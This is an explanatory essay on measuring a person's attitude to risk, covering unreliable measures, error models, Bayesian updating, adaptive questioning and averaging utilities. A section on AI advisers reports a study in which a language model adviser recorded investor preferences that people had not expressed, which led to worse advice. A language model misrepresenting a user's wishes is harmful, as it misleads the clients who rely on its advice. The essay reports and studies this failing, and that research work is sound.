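Based on these figures, random error could explain most of the disagreement between tasks, but not the disagreement between tasks and self-ratings, which stays large after the correction.

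Random error explains less in the Basel and Berlin data, even among tasks, where correcting a correlation of 0.08 for a retest correlation of 0.46 raises it to only about 0.17. The difference from the surveys may come from the choice of tasks. Most of the survey tasks concerned investing, gambling or insurance, while Frey and colleagues included card games and a driving test, and found that only the tasks with described lotteries had much in common. When they applied the correction to every pair of measures, the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. They also warned that the correction exaggerates correlations when reliabilities are low, so the 0.80 in the table may be too high.

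Bagaïni and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by examining why some pairs of measures agree more than others. Reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variance in agreement. It should have explained much more if random error were the main obstacle, because two reliable measures would then agree much better than two unreliable ones. Whether the two measures concerned the same part of life explained 11.2 percent of the variance, and whether they came from the same category explained 7.5 percent.

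This test would miss the effect of random error if all the measures were equally unreliable, because error could then lower every correlation without explaining any of the differences between them. But reliability varied widely, so the test could have detected an effect. A bigger reservation is that everything Bagaïni and colleagues considered explained only 27.6 percent of the variance.

Random error is therefore a good reason to distrust a single result from a single task, but it does not adequately explain why a man who calls himself cautious chooses risky lotteries.

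### Attitudes made up during the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a pattern called preference reversal. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic and others concluded that people construct a preference when asked, rather than recalling a stored one, and that they construct different preferences when choosing between bets than when pricing them.

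*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow from the pattern alone. If everyone in a group slightly prefers the safer of two bets but slips 10 percent of the time when choosing directly, 90 percent will pick the safer bet. Naming a value for each bet is harder, and if they slip 40 percent of the time when doing so, only 60 percent will value the safer bet more highly. The two methods give very different results although nobody's preference has changed. Stable preferences require only that a person's probability of choosing the safer bet and probability of valuing it more highly are both above one half or both below it.

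O'Donoghue and colleagues then re-examined 323 earlier experiments. In most of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing, as the older literature had reported. But only 20 percent of the experiments had results statistically incompatible with stable preferences, even under the strictest assumptions about error and differences between people.

O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a stronger test on a second set of data, in which the same people had made both choices and valuations. They rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of results. However, they had to assume that preferences and errors follow a normal distribution, and a failure of that assumption could also produce a rejection. Choosing made people look more cautious than valuing did in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the rest.

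O'Donoghue and colleagues found that when people compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in a direct choice than in a valuation. They count a list of sure amounts as a valuation. So the man may refuse the wealth gamble when someone offers it to him, yet fill in a list in a way that implies he should accept.

Self-ratings can be steady even if people construct their attitudes on the spot, because they may draw on the same memories and ways of judging each time. Rolison (2023), in *The Psychological Drivers of Self-Reported Risk Preference*, asked people how they had judged a set of risky activities. Some had weighed risks against rewards, while others had relied on intuition, imagination or feeling. Rolison found that people's ways of judging were stable over time. Frey and colleagues suggest that different self-rating questions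 may bring the same episodes to mind. Behavioural tasks have unfamiliar formats and rules, so each one may prompt a different way of thinking.

A high retest correlation therefore shows that a person will probably answer the same question the same way again, but not that he had the attitude before anyone asked, or that a differently worded question would reveal it.

### Different attitudes in different parts of life

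People could also have several steady attitudes to risk. A surgeon who rides a motorcycle may keep all her savings in a bank account, and she would have to average the two attitudes to answer a general question. In support of this, Frey and colleagues found narrower factors alongside the general one, including factors for health, finance, recreation, traffic and work. In the meta-analysis, the characteristic of the measures that best predicted agreement between them was a shared subject.

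But differences in topic cannot explain most of the disagreement the man faces, because all his questions are about money. Behavioural tasks are nearly always about money too, and they agree poorly with one another and with self-ratings. Bagaïni and colleagues reran their analysis with all the tasks grouped into a single financial category and got comparable results.

Zhu and colleagues cite a study that measured attitudes to risk with both monetary and medical decisions and found a correlation of 0.48 to 0.54 between the two. The Holt and Laury list and the Eckel and Grossman set, which are both about money, correlated at less than 0.2. The comparison is loose because these are separate studies with different participants, but it suggests that changing the method can matter more than changing what the decisions are about.

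Another problem is that frequency measures also reflect opportunity. Bagaïni and colleagues give the example of a car owner, who has more chances to drive dangerously than someone without a car. The man's review of his past decisions has the same weakness.

### Difficulty mistaken for caution

A person who finds a gamble hard to evaluate may avoid it or fall back on a middling answer, and a researcher will record either as a risk attitude. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study this as cognitive uncertainty, meaning a person's doubt about which decision is best for them. In that research, less confident people generally respond less to changes in the details of a problem, according to *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026). Someone who responds too little to the odds will undervalue a 90 percent chance of $25, which looks like caution, and overvalue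 a 10 percent chance of $25, which looks like a taste for risk.

Careless answers can also look like an attitude to risk. A person who tossed a coin in each row of the Holt and Laury list would make five safe choices on average, which implies a γ between 0.15 and 0.41. In the man's own list, where the sure amounts run from 90 to 110, random answers would centre on 100 and imply a γ of about 1.7. If he couldn't decide how to divide his savings and put half into each asset, his γ would be about 1.6. So with both of his main methods, a thoughtless answer would put him close to 1.67, the borderline between accepting and refusing the wealth gamble.

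*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. People with lower ability made more errors, and whether those errors looked like caution or boldness depended on the design of the task. This counts against the idea that difficulty generally makes people cautious, since people who are worse at reasoning should then look more cautious on average.

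Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless versions of them. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In the ordinary version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which he called a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes. If 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, the mirror paid $22.50 for certain, so anyone who valued it at any other amount had made a mistake.

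Participants undervalued lotteries with likely gains and overvalued those with unlikely ones, and did the reverse for losses. They misvalued the riskless mirrors in the same way, and the pattern was 97 percent as strong as in the lotteries. People who strayed far from the average in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a risk attitude in such experiments is a response to complexity. He also found that changing the method of asking for values altered the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

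One of the researchers who reanalysed Oprea's data argued on the research blog Data Colada that many participants had not understood the experiment. Three quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. About 21 percent of all participants, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance. Confused people tend to answer near the middle of the scale, which is too high for an unlikely prize and too low for a likely one, so confusion alone can create the pattern Oprea found. But confusion may not fully explain his results, because the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong among people who had made no errors in training.

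Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments that help settle the matter. In the first, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. Some choices were between a sure amount and a gamble for $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payout about as often as it was $1 below, so someone who cared only about the average would take it about half the time. Other choices used the same layout, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula.

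Some participants filled in a table of the odds and payments before each choice. They took the sure amount instead of the gamble 74 percent of the time. They did so 75 percent of the time when their tables were correct and 67 percent when the tables contained errors. So the people who understood the gamble best were, if anything, more cautious.

The riskless choices gave a very different result. Participants who had not filled in tables beforehand chose the smaller payment 24 percent of the time, and their mistakes resembled caution, much as in Oprea's experiment. Those who had filled in tables first made mistakes 11 percent of the time, and their mistakes looked much less like caution. Bernheim and colleagues found that this happened mainly because people mistook the riskless choices for gambles.

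This is fairly strong evidence that caution about small, simple gambles is not just an arithmetic mistake. The evidence is incomplete because about a quarter of the objective errors in the riskless choices went uncaught even with correct tables. The prizes were also small, and there are good reasons besides arithmetic to doubt that people should be so cautious about $30.

More elaborate methods may be less reliable. Caferra and colleagues had 97 economics students make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds with dice. Students who made mistakes in recording the results of a long price list were more likely to become more cautious afterwards. Mistakes had no such effect with the simpler method of picking one lottery from an ordered set. Each method produced only about 40 usable results, so this is weak evidence, but it is another reason to prefer simple questions.

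The wealth gamble has two outcomes and even odds, so the man can easily check whether he is having trouble valuing it. He can ask himself what he would pay to receive half of 70 plus half of 160 with certainty. If he does not see at once that this is worth 115, he should work through the numbers before he draws any conclusions from his answers.

### When your own results disagree

A self-rating can disagree with a γ from a list without either being wrong. Such measures correlate so weakly that they disagree almost as often as two unrelated questions would. Part of the reason may be that people understand the word "risk" in different ways. Zhu and colleagues cite researchers who suggest that self-ratings reflect how reckless people think they are in daily life, while lotteries concern only the spread of payouts. The man can ask himself which of these he had in mind when he rated himself. If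 he was thinking of motorcycles, he can ignore the rating when he decides what to do with his savings.

An extreme answer to a single question probably overstates how unusual the person is. Bakshi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula. In its simplest form, it takes the average for similar people and adds a fraction of the gap between that average and the person's own answer. The fraction is the reliability of the question. Suppose the man rates his willingness to take financial risks at 2, and people like him average 4.3, as the Dutch workers in the previous section did. With a reliability of 0.54, the best estimate of his true rating is 4.3 + 0.54 × (2 − 4.3), or about 3.1. If he knows more about himself than his answer shows, for instance from years of bank statements, he should give the group average less weight.

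Repeating a question helps if the problem is random error. When the errors are independent, the average of n answers to a question with reliability r has a reliability of

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Answering the financial rating four times would raise its reliability from 0.54 to 0.82. A typical behavioural task, with a reliability of 0.25, would have to be done twelve times to reach 0.8. The man should leave enough time between attempts to forget his earlier answers, because repeating an answer from memory also repeats its error.

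He should also change the range of his list. If he replaces the sure amounts of 90 to 110 with 80 to 100, the middle of the list moves from 100 to 90, and switching there implies a γ of about 3.1 instead of 1.7. If he still switches at the same sum as before, it probably reflects his preference. If his switching point moves with the list, his answer depends on where the middle is.

Feeling unsure about an answer is not a good reason to throw it out. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in their choices between gambles. In half the cases, the most important reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that pointed to a possible mistake, such as not having understood the options, were the most important in only 22 percent. Some doubt is natural in anyone who accepts a real risk, even someone who has thought it through well.

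If the same gap appears every time, random error is no longer a good explanation. Suppose the man's list keeps giving a γ of about 2 and his division of savings keeps giving 3. He may be responding to the form of the questions, and repeating them will not show which form brings out his real attitude, or whether he has one that does not depend on the form. He can give more weight to the question that most resembles his actual decision. If he can choose his stake, a γ of 2 implies a stake of about 40 and a γ of 3 about 27, and he has no good grounds yet for ruling out either.

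## Turning answers into a distribution over risk attitudes

The man's conflicting answers do not rule out either of the attitudes he takes seriously, but they may still favour one. He can use Bayesian inference to work out by how much. He starts with a credence in each candidate, called a prior. He then estimates how likely a person with each attitude would be to give the answers he gave, and uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods with his priors into new credences. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses two candidates, γ = 1 and γ = 3.

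### Updating on one answer

Suppose he starts with a credence of 50 percent in each. Someone offers him the wealth gamble or a sure 92.6, and he takes the gamble. A person with γ = 1 values the gamble at 105.8 and would usually take it, say with probability 0.80. A person with γ = 3 values it at 90.7, slightly less than the sure amount, so he ought to refuse, but the two options are close enough that he would still take the gamble with probability 0.45.

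| Candidate | Credence before | Chance of taking the gamble | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.64 |
| γ = 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.625, which was the overall probability that he would take the gamble. Dividing each product by 0.625 gives new credences of 64 percent for γ = 1 and 36 percent for γ = 3, which later sections use.

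The answer was fairly weak evidence, because a person with γ = 1 is only 1.78 times as likely to give it (0.80 / 0.45). A refusal would have been stronger evidence. The probabilities of refusing are 0.20 and 0.55, so a refusal would have lowered his credence in γ = 1 to 27 percent.

The same steps work with more candidate values of γ. If he had started with equal credences in γ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, his credences after taking the gamble would have run from 30 percent for γ = 0 down to 8 percent for γ = 5.

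### Error models

The figures 0.80 and 0.45 come from an error model, a rule for how often a person with a given attitude gives each answer. Some such rule is necessary because people contradict themselves. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice again repeat their answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time. If a person slips at a constant rate, that means he picks the option he really prefers about 85 to 92 percent of the time. (Two answers also agree when he slips twice.)

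The simplest error model uses a constant slip rate, such as 10 percent. At that rate, the man's choice would have raised his credence in γ = 1 to 90 percent. But a constant rate doesn't account for how close the options are. Someone with γ = 3 is more likely to slip when the sure amount is 92.6 than when it is 140.

The probabilities in the table allow for this by adding random noise to the values in money:

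P(takes the gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − S)/s)).

Here C is the candidate's certainty equivalent for the gamble, S is the sure amount, and s is the size of the noise, which is 9.5 in this example. When C equals S, the person is equally likely to choose the gamble or the sure amount. As the gap between C and S grows, mistakes become rare.

Economists more often add the noise to expected utility, which is called a random utility model. Such a model can badly misrepresent how risk attitudes affect choices. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) gives the example of a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Only people with a γ below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, so the chance of taking it should keep falling as γ rises. The middle column below follows the paper's formula, and the last column adds the noise to γ instead.

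| γ | Chance of taking the gamble, noise in expected utility | Chance of taking the gamble, noise in γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 | 23% | 34% |
| 2 | 33% | 18% |
| 3 | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 44% | 2% |

In the middle column, the chance stops falling at about γ = 0.75 and then rises, because the power formula gives smaller utility numbers as γ increases. The noise stays the same size, so it becomes much larger than the differences between the options, and very cautious people choose almost at random.

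This can reverse the meaning of an answer. If the man took the $60 gamble and updated with the middle column, his credence in γ = 3 would rise from 50 to 63 percent, so he would be treating a long shot as evidence of caution. If he used the last column instead, his credence in γ = 1 would rise to 79 percent.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, as long as the noise has the same distribution for every option and utility takes either common form, power or exponential. Larger prizes make the problem worse. In the wealth gamble, if the noise is set so that a person with γ = 1 takes the gamble over 92.6 with probability 0.80, a person with γ = 3 takes it about half the time, and would also choose a sure 70 over a sure 160 about half the time.

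The effect on real estimates is smaller but noticeable. Apesteguia and Ballester analysed the lottery choices of 253 people and estimated a γ of 0.66 with the usual model, which puts the noise in expected utility, and 0.75 with noise in γ. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. A cautious person who relies on the usual model may therefore underestimate his own risk aversion.

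They recommend putting the noise in γ. The man's γ then varies around its usual value between occasions, and he takes the wealth gamble over 92.6 whenever γ is below about 2.7. With this model, the chance of a risky choice always falls as risk aversion rises. But it doesn't allow for careless mistakes. If someone picks a sure $2.00 over a sure $3.85, as a few people do in the last row of the Holt and Laury list, that answer has probability zero under every candidate value of γ, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Adding a small probability of a mistaken choice solves this.

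Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree with the criticism but think it goes too far. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome and differ only in how spread out their good outcomes are. An extremely cautious person cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, so he is nearly indifferent between them. A moderately cautious person more strongly prefers the safer one. It is therefore reasonable for the extremely cautious person to choose the riskier gamble more often than the moderately cautious person does, and the problem is with the question, which is a poor test of risk aversion.

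Keffert and Schweizer prefer to put the noise in a risk premium, the amount of money that would make the worse option as good as the better one. Noise in certainty equivalents also works properly when one of the options is a sure amount, so the formula with s is safe for the man's list. With power utility, it can fail when both options are risky.

Chen and Liu keep the noise in expected utility but scale every utility curve to run from 0 at the lowest outcome to 1 at the highest. This prevents the utility differences from vanishing for cautious people. If both of the man's candidate utility curves run from 0 at 70 to 1 at 160, and he again takes the gamble with probability 0.80 when γ = 1, then he takes it with probability 0.44 when γ = 3, instead of 0.50.

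For this one answer, the choice between the more careful models makes little difference.

| Error model | γ = 1 takes the gamble | γ = 3 takes the gamble | Credence in γ = 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Constant slips of 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Noise in money | 0.80 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Noise in γ | 0.80 | 0.44 | 65% |
| Noise in expected utility | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62% |

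### How a wrong error model creates false confidence

Small mistakes in an error model add up over several answers. Suppose the man faces five choices like the one above and takes the gamble in four. If the true probability of his taking each gamble is 0.80 when γ = 1 and 0.45 otherwise, his credence in γ = 1 should be 78 percent. If he assumes a constant slip rate of 10 percent, he gets 99.9 percent from the same answers.

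If his γ is really 3, there is a 41 percent chance that he will take the gamble in at least three of the five choices. With the constant slip rate, he would then be at least 90 percent sure, wrongly, that his γ is 1. With the correct model, he would be only 43 percent sure of that after three acceptances and two refusals.

This use of Bayes' rule also assumes that his errors are independent. If he remembers his first answer and repeats it four times, he has learned nothing new, but entering all five answers would raise his credence in γ = 1 to 95 percent. The same problem arises if he misunderstands all five questions in the same way.

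He may also have left his true γ off his list of candidates. Suppose it is really 2, so that he takes the gamble 62 percent of the time. If he accepts 62 of 100 such gambles, he will be 94 percent sure that his γ is 3, but if he accepts 65, he will be 88 percent sure that it is 1. Which wrong value he believes depends on chance, and more questions will not help until he adds γ = 2 to the list. He should therefore spread his candidates over the whole range he finds plausible.

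He can guard against a wrong noise level by treating it as another unknown. Chen and Liu estimate the noise together with the utility curve, and he can estimate it roughly by repeating some questions after he has forgotten his answers. If he can't decide between the two error models above, he can give each a credence of one half. After four acceptances and one refusal, his credence in γ = 1 would then be 87 percent instead of 99.9 percent.

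Borrowing a noise level from other people is risky. When Keffert and Schweizer assumed the same noise in expected utility for everyone, the individual estimates of γ bunched into a narrow range. Estimating each person's noise separately spread them out again.

### Starting from other people's attitudes

Starting at 50 percent each is a convention for someone who knows nothing else. If the man knew that 70 percent of comparable people were closer to γ = 3, he could start at 30 percent for γ = 1. Choosing the gamble over 92.6 would then raise that to only 43 percent, so he would still think γ = 3 more likely.

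In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) show how to build a prior from a database of other people's utilities. They assume that the population contains several types of people, and that utilities within each type vary around a typical pattern. An algorithm estimates the types from the data, because nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. A new person's answers then indicate which type he probably belongs to and how he differs from others of that type.

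With only one type, this amounts to moving an extreme answer toward the average, as the previous section described. With several types, the result can be very different. Suppose 70 percent of people have a γ around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 30 percent have a γ around 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The man's answers give an estimate of 3, with a standard error of 1. He then has a 43 percent chance of being the bolder type, in which case his expected γ is about 1.4, and a 57 percent chance of being the cautious type, in which case it is about 3.5. If he ignored the types, his single estimate would be about 2.7, which few people of either type have.

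Chajewska and Koller tested the method on women deciding about prenatal tests for Down's syndrome. The decision had 66 realistic outcomes, which combined factors such as the kind of test, its result and a possible miscarriage. Interviewers could ask about roughly ten an hour, so a complete interview would have taken more than six hours. The data covered 22 outcomes for each of 51 women, and models with three types of women fitted best. In separate tests on artificial data, estimates that combined a person's answers with information about the population were closer to the true utilities than estimates from the answers alone.

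Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that fifty-one women are too few to show what the types really are. The two ways of asking the women also gave very different utilities, so they had to analyse the two sets of answers separately. The man should likewise avoid a prior based on small lotteries when his own answers concern his savings.

Another objection to a prior based on a person's sex or age is that it stereotypes people. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) raise this worry in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, noting that women are more cautious than men on average, though some researchers dispute the evidence. The man can reduce this problem by asking enough questions that his answers outweigh the prior.

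### Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

Many questions on a fixed list have answers that are almost certain in advance. Adaptive questioning instead uses the current credences to choose each question. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, describes a procedure that starts with a prior, asks the question expected to be most informative, updates on the answer, and repeats.

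The man can do this by comparing sure amounts with the wealth gamble. If he starts with a 50 percent probability on each candidate, he can calculate how likely the one he favours after the answer is to be right.

| Sure amount | γ = 1 takes the gamble | γ = 3 takes the gamble | Chance of favouring the right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 59% |
| 92.6 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 98 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 69% |
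| 110 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 64% |

The best sure amount is about 98, halfway between the two certainty equivalents. At 80, he would probably take the gamble under either value of γ, so he would learn little. Once his credences are 64 and 36 percent, the best amount falls to about 91. A person with γ = 1 would rarely refuse the gamble at that amount, so a refusal would be strong evidence against γ = 1, the value he considers more likely.

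In simulations by Chapman and colleagues, this approach was about twice as accurate as established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans with real payments, it was faster and its results were more stable over time. It also showed a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods did. Noisy measurement may be part of the reason the meta-analysis in the previous section found no credible link.

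Chajewska and Koller suggest choosing questions by how much the answers could improve the decision. These are not always the questions that reveal the most about γ. If the man must take the whole wealth gamble or none of it, he only needs to know whether his γ is above or below 1.67. Asking whether it is 3 or 5 would not help him decide, because both are above 1.67.

Other researchers use answers to eliminate candidates. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) start with every utility curve that never falls as wealth rises. At each step, their algorithm finds the direction in which the remaining curves differ most and builds a choice between a gamble and a sure amount to separate them. It then discards the curves that are inconsistent with the answer. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust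 CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) extend the method to people who also overweight or underweight probabilities. Both papers then base decisions on the worst case among the remaining candidates.

These methods don't assume that the man's preferences follow the power formula, but the basic version treats every answer as correct. If he took the gamble over 92.6, it would discard every power curve with a γ above about 2.7, including γ = 3, and no later answer could restore γ = 3, even if that choice was a mistake. Bayesian updating still gives γ = 3 a 36 percent probability, which makes more sense for people who contradict themselves about one time in five.

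Adaptive questioning also needs a rule for when to stop. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proposes one for people choosing the best of several alternatives. After each comparison, the program re-ranks the alternatives and usually asks the person to compare the current leader with its strongest untested rival. It stops when there is at most a 10 percent chance that the leader is more than 5 percent worse than the best alternative.

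In simulations, the rule saved between 11 and 36 percent of the additional comparisons. Among the runs it stopped, the loss exceeded 5 percent in at most 9.5 percent of cases, close to the guaranteed limit of 10 percent. Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not invalidate the rule, because the update already takes those answers into account. But the guarantee depends on how much noise is assumed, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek advise assuming a fairly high level.

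The man can apply the same idea to his risk attitude, although their study is about something else. If he accepts the wealth gamble and his γ is really 3, he gives up a sure 100 for something worth 90.7 to him, a loss of 9.3 percent. On his current credences, the chance of this is 36 percent, so by this rule he should keep asking. Three more acceptances in a row, each as informative as the first, would cut that chance to 9 percent, and he could stop. One refusal would cancel almost two acceptances, so mixed answers could keep him asking for a long time. The monetary value of learning more depends on how long he will use the result, which a later section covers.

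### Advisers and AI systems that learn a client's attitude

A financial adviser has the same problem with less information, because he sees only what the client says and does. AI systems that advise people or act for them face it too. In an OpenAI-funded report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues ask how an AI system that books trips or invests money could learn how much risk its user wants to take.

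Three ways of learning a user's risk attitudes need different data. In imitation learning, the system copies the user's past behaviour or infers the goals behind it. Prompting gives the system a description in words, such as an instruction to be cautious. In preference modelling, the user compares options and the system fits a function that predicts the answers, much like the Bayesian procedure above.

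Clatterbuck and colleagues think preference modelling is poorly suited to risk attitudes. It usually relies on hypothetical choices between lotteries, but the results differ between methods and often fail to predict real choices. A finely tuned model will therefore fit the noise. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks are more stable, so a few broad classes may work better. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking the user the general risk question and using the answer to assign them to one of five classes. The classes are illustrated here by how early the system would get the user to the airport for an international flight.

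| Rating from 0 to 10 | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average aversion | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The proposal takes little effort and is easy to understand, and a user can see which class he is in and object. But a two-point change like those in the Berlin retest would move a person to a different class, unless it was between 4 and 6. Someone also has to decide what each class means for a given decision. Three hours is a plausible reading of a 5 for a flight, but the rating doesn't show how many shares a person who answers 5 should hold.

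There is also a good case for learning. Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves expect learned models to do better than any existing formal theory of risk, because people seem to follow different theories, and the same person may follow different ones in different situations. An investment program with access to a client's trading records has data on his real choices and the prices of what he could have bought instead. If he rates himself 3 but keeps buying volatile shares, those purchases are evidence that the program would not use if it assigned him to a fixed class.

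The worry about fitting noise applies mainly to systems that settle on one precise value. With a realistic error model, a few noisy answers leave the credences widely spread, which reflects how weak the evidence is. Classes and learning can also be combined, with the class providing the prior and later choices updating it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a similar system that starts with a class and then learns within one area of life, so that what it learns from investments does not affect medical decisions. This seems better than either method alone, although they have not tested it and say it needs more research.

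*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model learns what an investor wants. Sixty-four people played investors described in short narratives. An adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, interviewed them and wrote down their preferences. A human expert did the same with a few participants per narrative. Random guesses about the preferences would have been right half the time.

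| Investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking, seeking undervalued shares | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

The model did little better than chance with the risk-taking investor. Some participants mixed up financial terms. The model sometimes recorded preferences that people had not expressed, especially when they sounded unsure or contradicted themselves, as people who don't know their own risk attitudes will. But the study only partly tested how well the model measures risk attitudes, since the preferences also covered industries, types of share and dividends. A larger model might do better.

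The mistakes affected the advice. Participants ranked four companies after discussing them with the adviser, and the researchers compared these rankings with an expert's. The average correlation was 0.11 when the adviser had no information about the investor, 0.48 when it had recorded most of the investor's preferences correctly, and −0.23 when it had not. An inaccurate profile therefore led to worse rankings than no profile. Takayanagi and colleagues also found that participants trusted the personalised adviser about as much as the uninformed one, so clients may not notice when an adviser has their preferences wrong.

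Language models can also rely too heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. They fitted simple statistical models to see what drove the recommendations. For most of the language models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon mattered much less, and income hardly at all. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Letting the models search the web reduced their reliance on risk tolerance in some parts of the portfolio and increased it in others.

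Nobody knows the correct weight, as Ross and Lo accept, and risk tolerance should matter a great deal. But a client's stated tolerance is a noisy answer to one question, and an adviser who follows it so closely is in effect using the error model with the error set to zero. This helps explain why the models Bakshi and colleagues tested changed their advice so much when only the risk answer changed.

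When the client says little, the model relies more on its own tendencies. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that telling GPT, Gemini and Llama to take on an investor's age, wealth or experience changed their risk profiles by different amounts. A model's default therefore works like a prior that the client did not choose and cannot see. Two clients with the same attitude may get different advice because they use different models.

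Someone who consults such a system can avoid giving it a single label. The man could ask what share of his savings to invest if his γ is 1 and what share if it is 3, without telling the system his credences of 64 and 36 percent. The system then only has to calculate the best investment for each attitude, and it can't turn his uncertainty into a confident guess about which attitude is his.

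## Averaging utilities and the need for a common scale

The man now has a credence of 64 percent in γ = 1 and 36 percent in γ = 3. He should accept the wealth gamble if γ = 1 is right and refuse it if γ = 3 is, so he needs a rule for combining them. The most natural rule treats his own attitude like any other unknown quantity. For each option, he works out the expected utility under each candidate and averages the results, using his credences as weights. He then takes the option with the highest average. This is the average-utility rule. In symbols,

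V(option) = p₁ × EU₁(option) + p₂ × EU₂(option) + …

where p₁ is his credence in the first candidate and EU₁ is the option's expected utility if that candidate is right.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) notes that expected utility is linear in the utility function. The man can therefore average the two utility functions first and then use the result as if it were his own. With the standard power formulas, his averaged function is U(x) = 0.64 ln x − 0.18/x². So someone who follows the rule behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a slightly unusual utility function.

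### The argument from unanimity

The main argument for averaging comes from a theorem about groups. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Broome (1990) states the result in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. Suppose that the preferences of each member and of the society obey expected utility theory. Suppose also that the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and that it prefers A to B whenever at least one member prefers A and nobody prefers B. Then the society's utility must be a sum of utility functions that represent its members' preferences.

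We can replace the members with candidate risk attitudes and the society with the man's overall preference. The unanimity condition then says that if he would prefer A to B whichever attitude is his, he should prefer A to B. That is hard to reject, because he can turn down an option that is worse for him on every value of γ he takes seriously without knowing which value is his.

The reasoning behind the theorem starts with two numbers for each option: its expected utility if γ = 1 and its expected utility if γ = 3. If two options have the same pair of numbers, he is indifferent between them under both candidates, so he must be indifferent overall. His overall utility therefore depends only on those two numbers. If a fair coin toss decides which of two options he gets, the expected utility of the toss under each candidate is halfway between those of the two options. His overall preferences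 also obey expected utility theory, so his overall utility for the toss must be halfway between his overall utilities for the two options. The same reasoning applies to biased coins. His overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the two numbers, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect his choices. The weights are positive because he must prefer an option that is better under one candidate and no worse under the other.

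Some well-known difficulties with the theorem matter less for one person than for a society. Broome explains that if people disagree about probabilities, no social preference can satisfy all the conditions. This problem does not arise for the man, because his candidates are guesses about how he feels about risk, and he has only one set of beliefs about the odds. Partly because of such disagreements, some economists, and Broome in earlier work, have defended a weaker condition that requires a society to follow unanimous preferences about final outcomes but not about gambles. The weaker condition would not help the man, because under both candidates he prefers more wealth to less, and they differ only about gambles. Broome also shows that the proof needs much stronger assumptions in Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of expected utility theory, but Harsanyi's original proof assumes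 known, objective odds, which the wealth gamble has.

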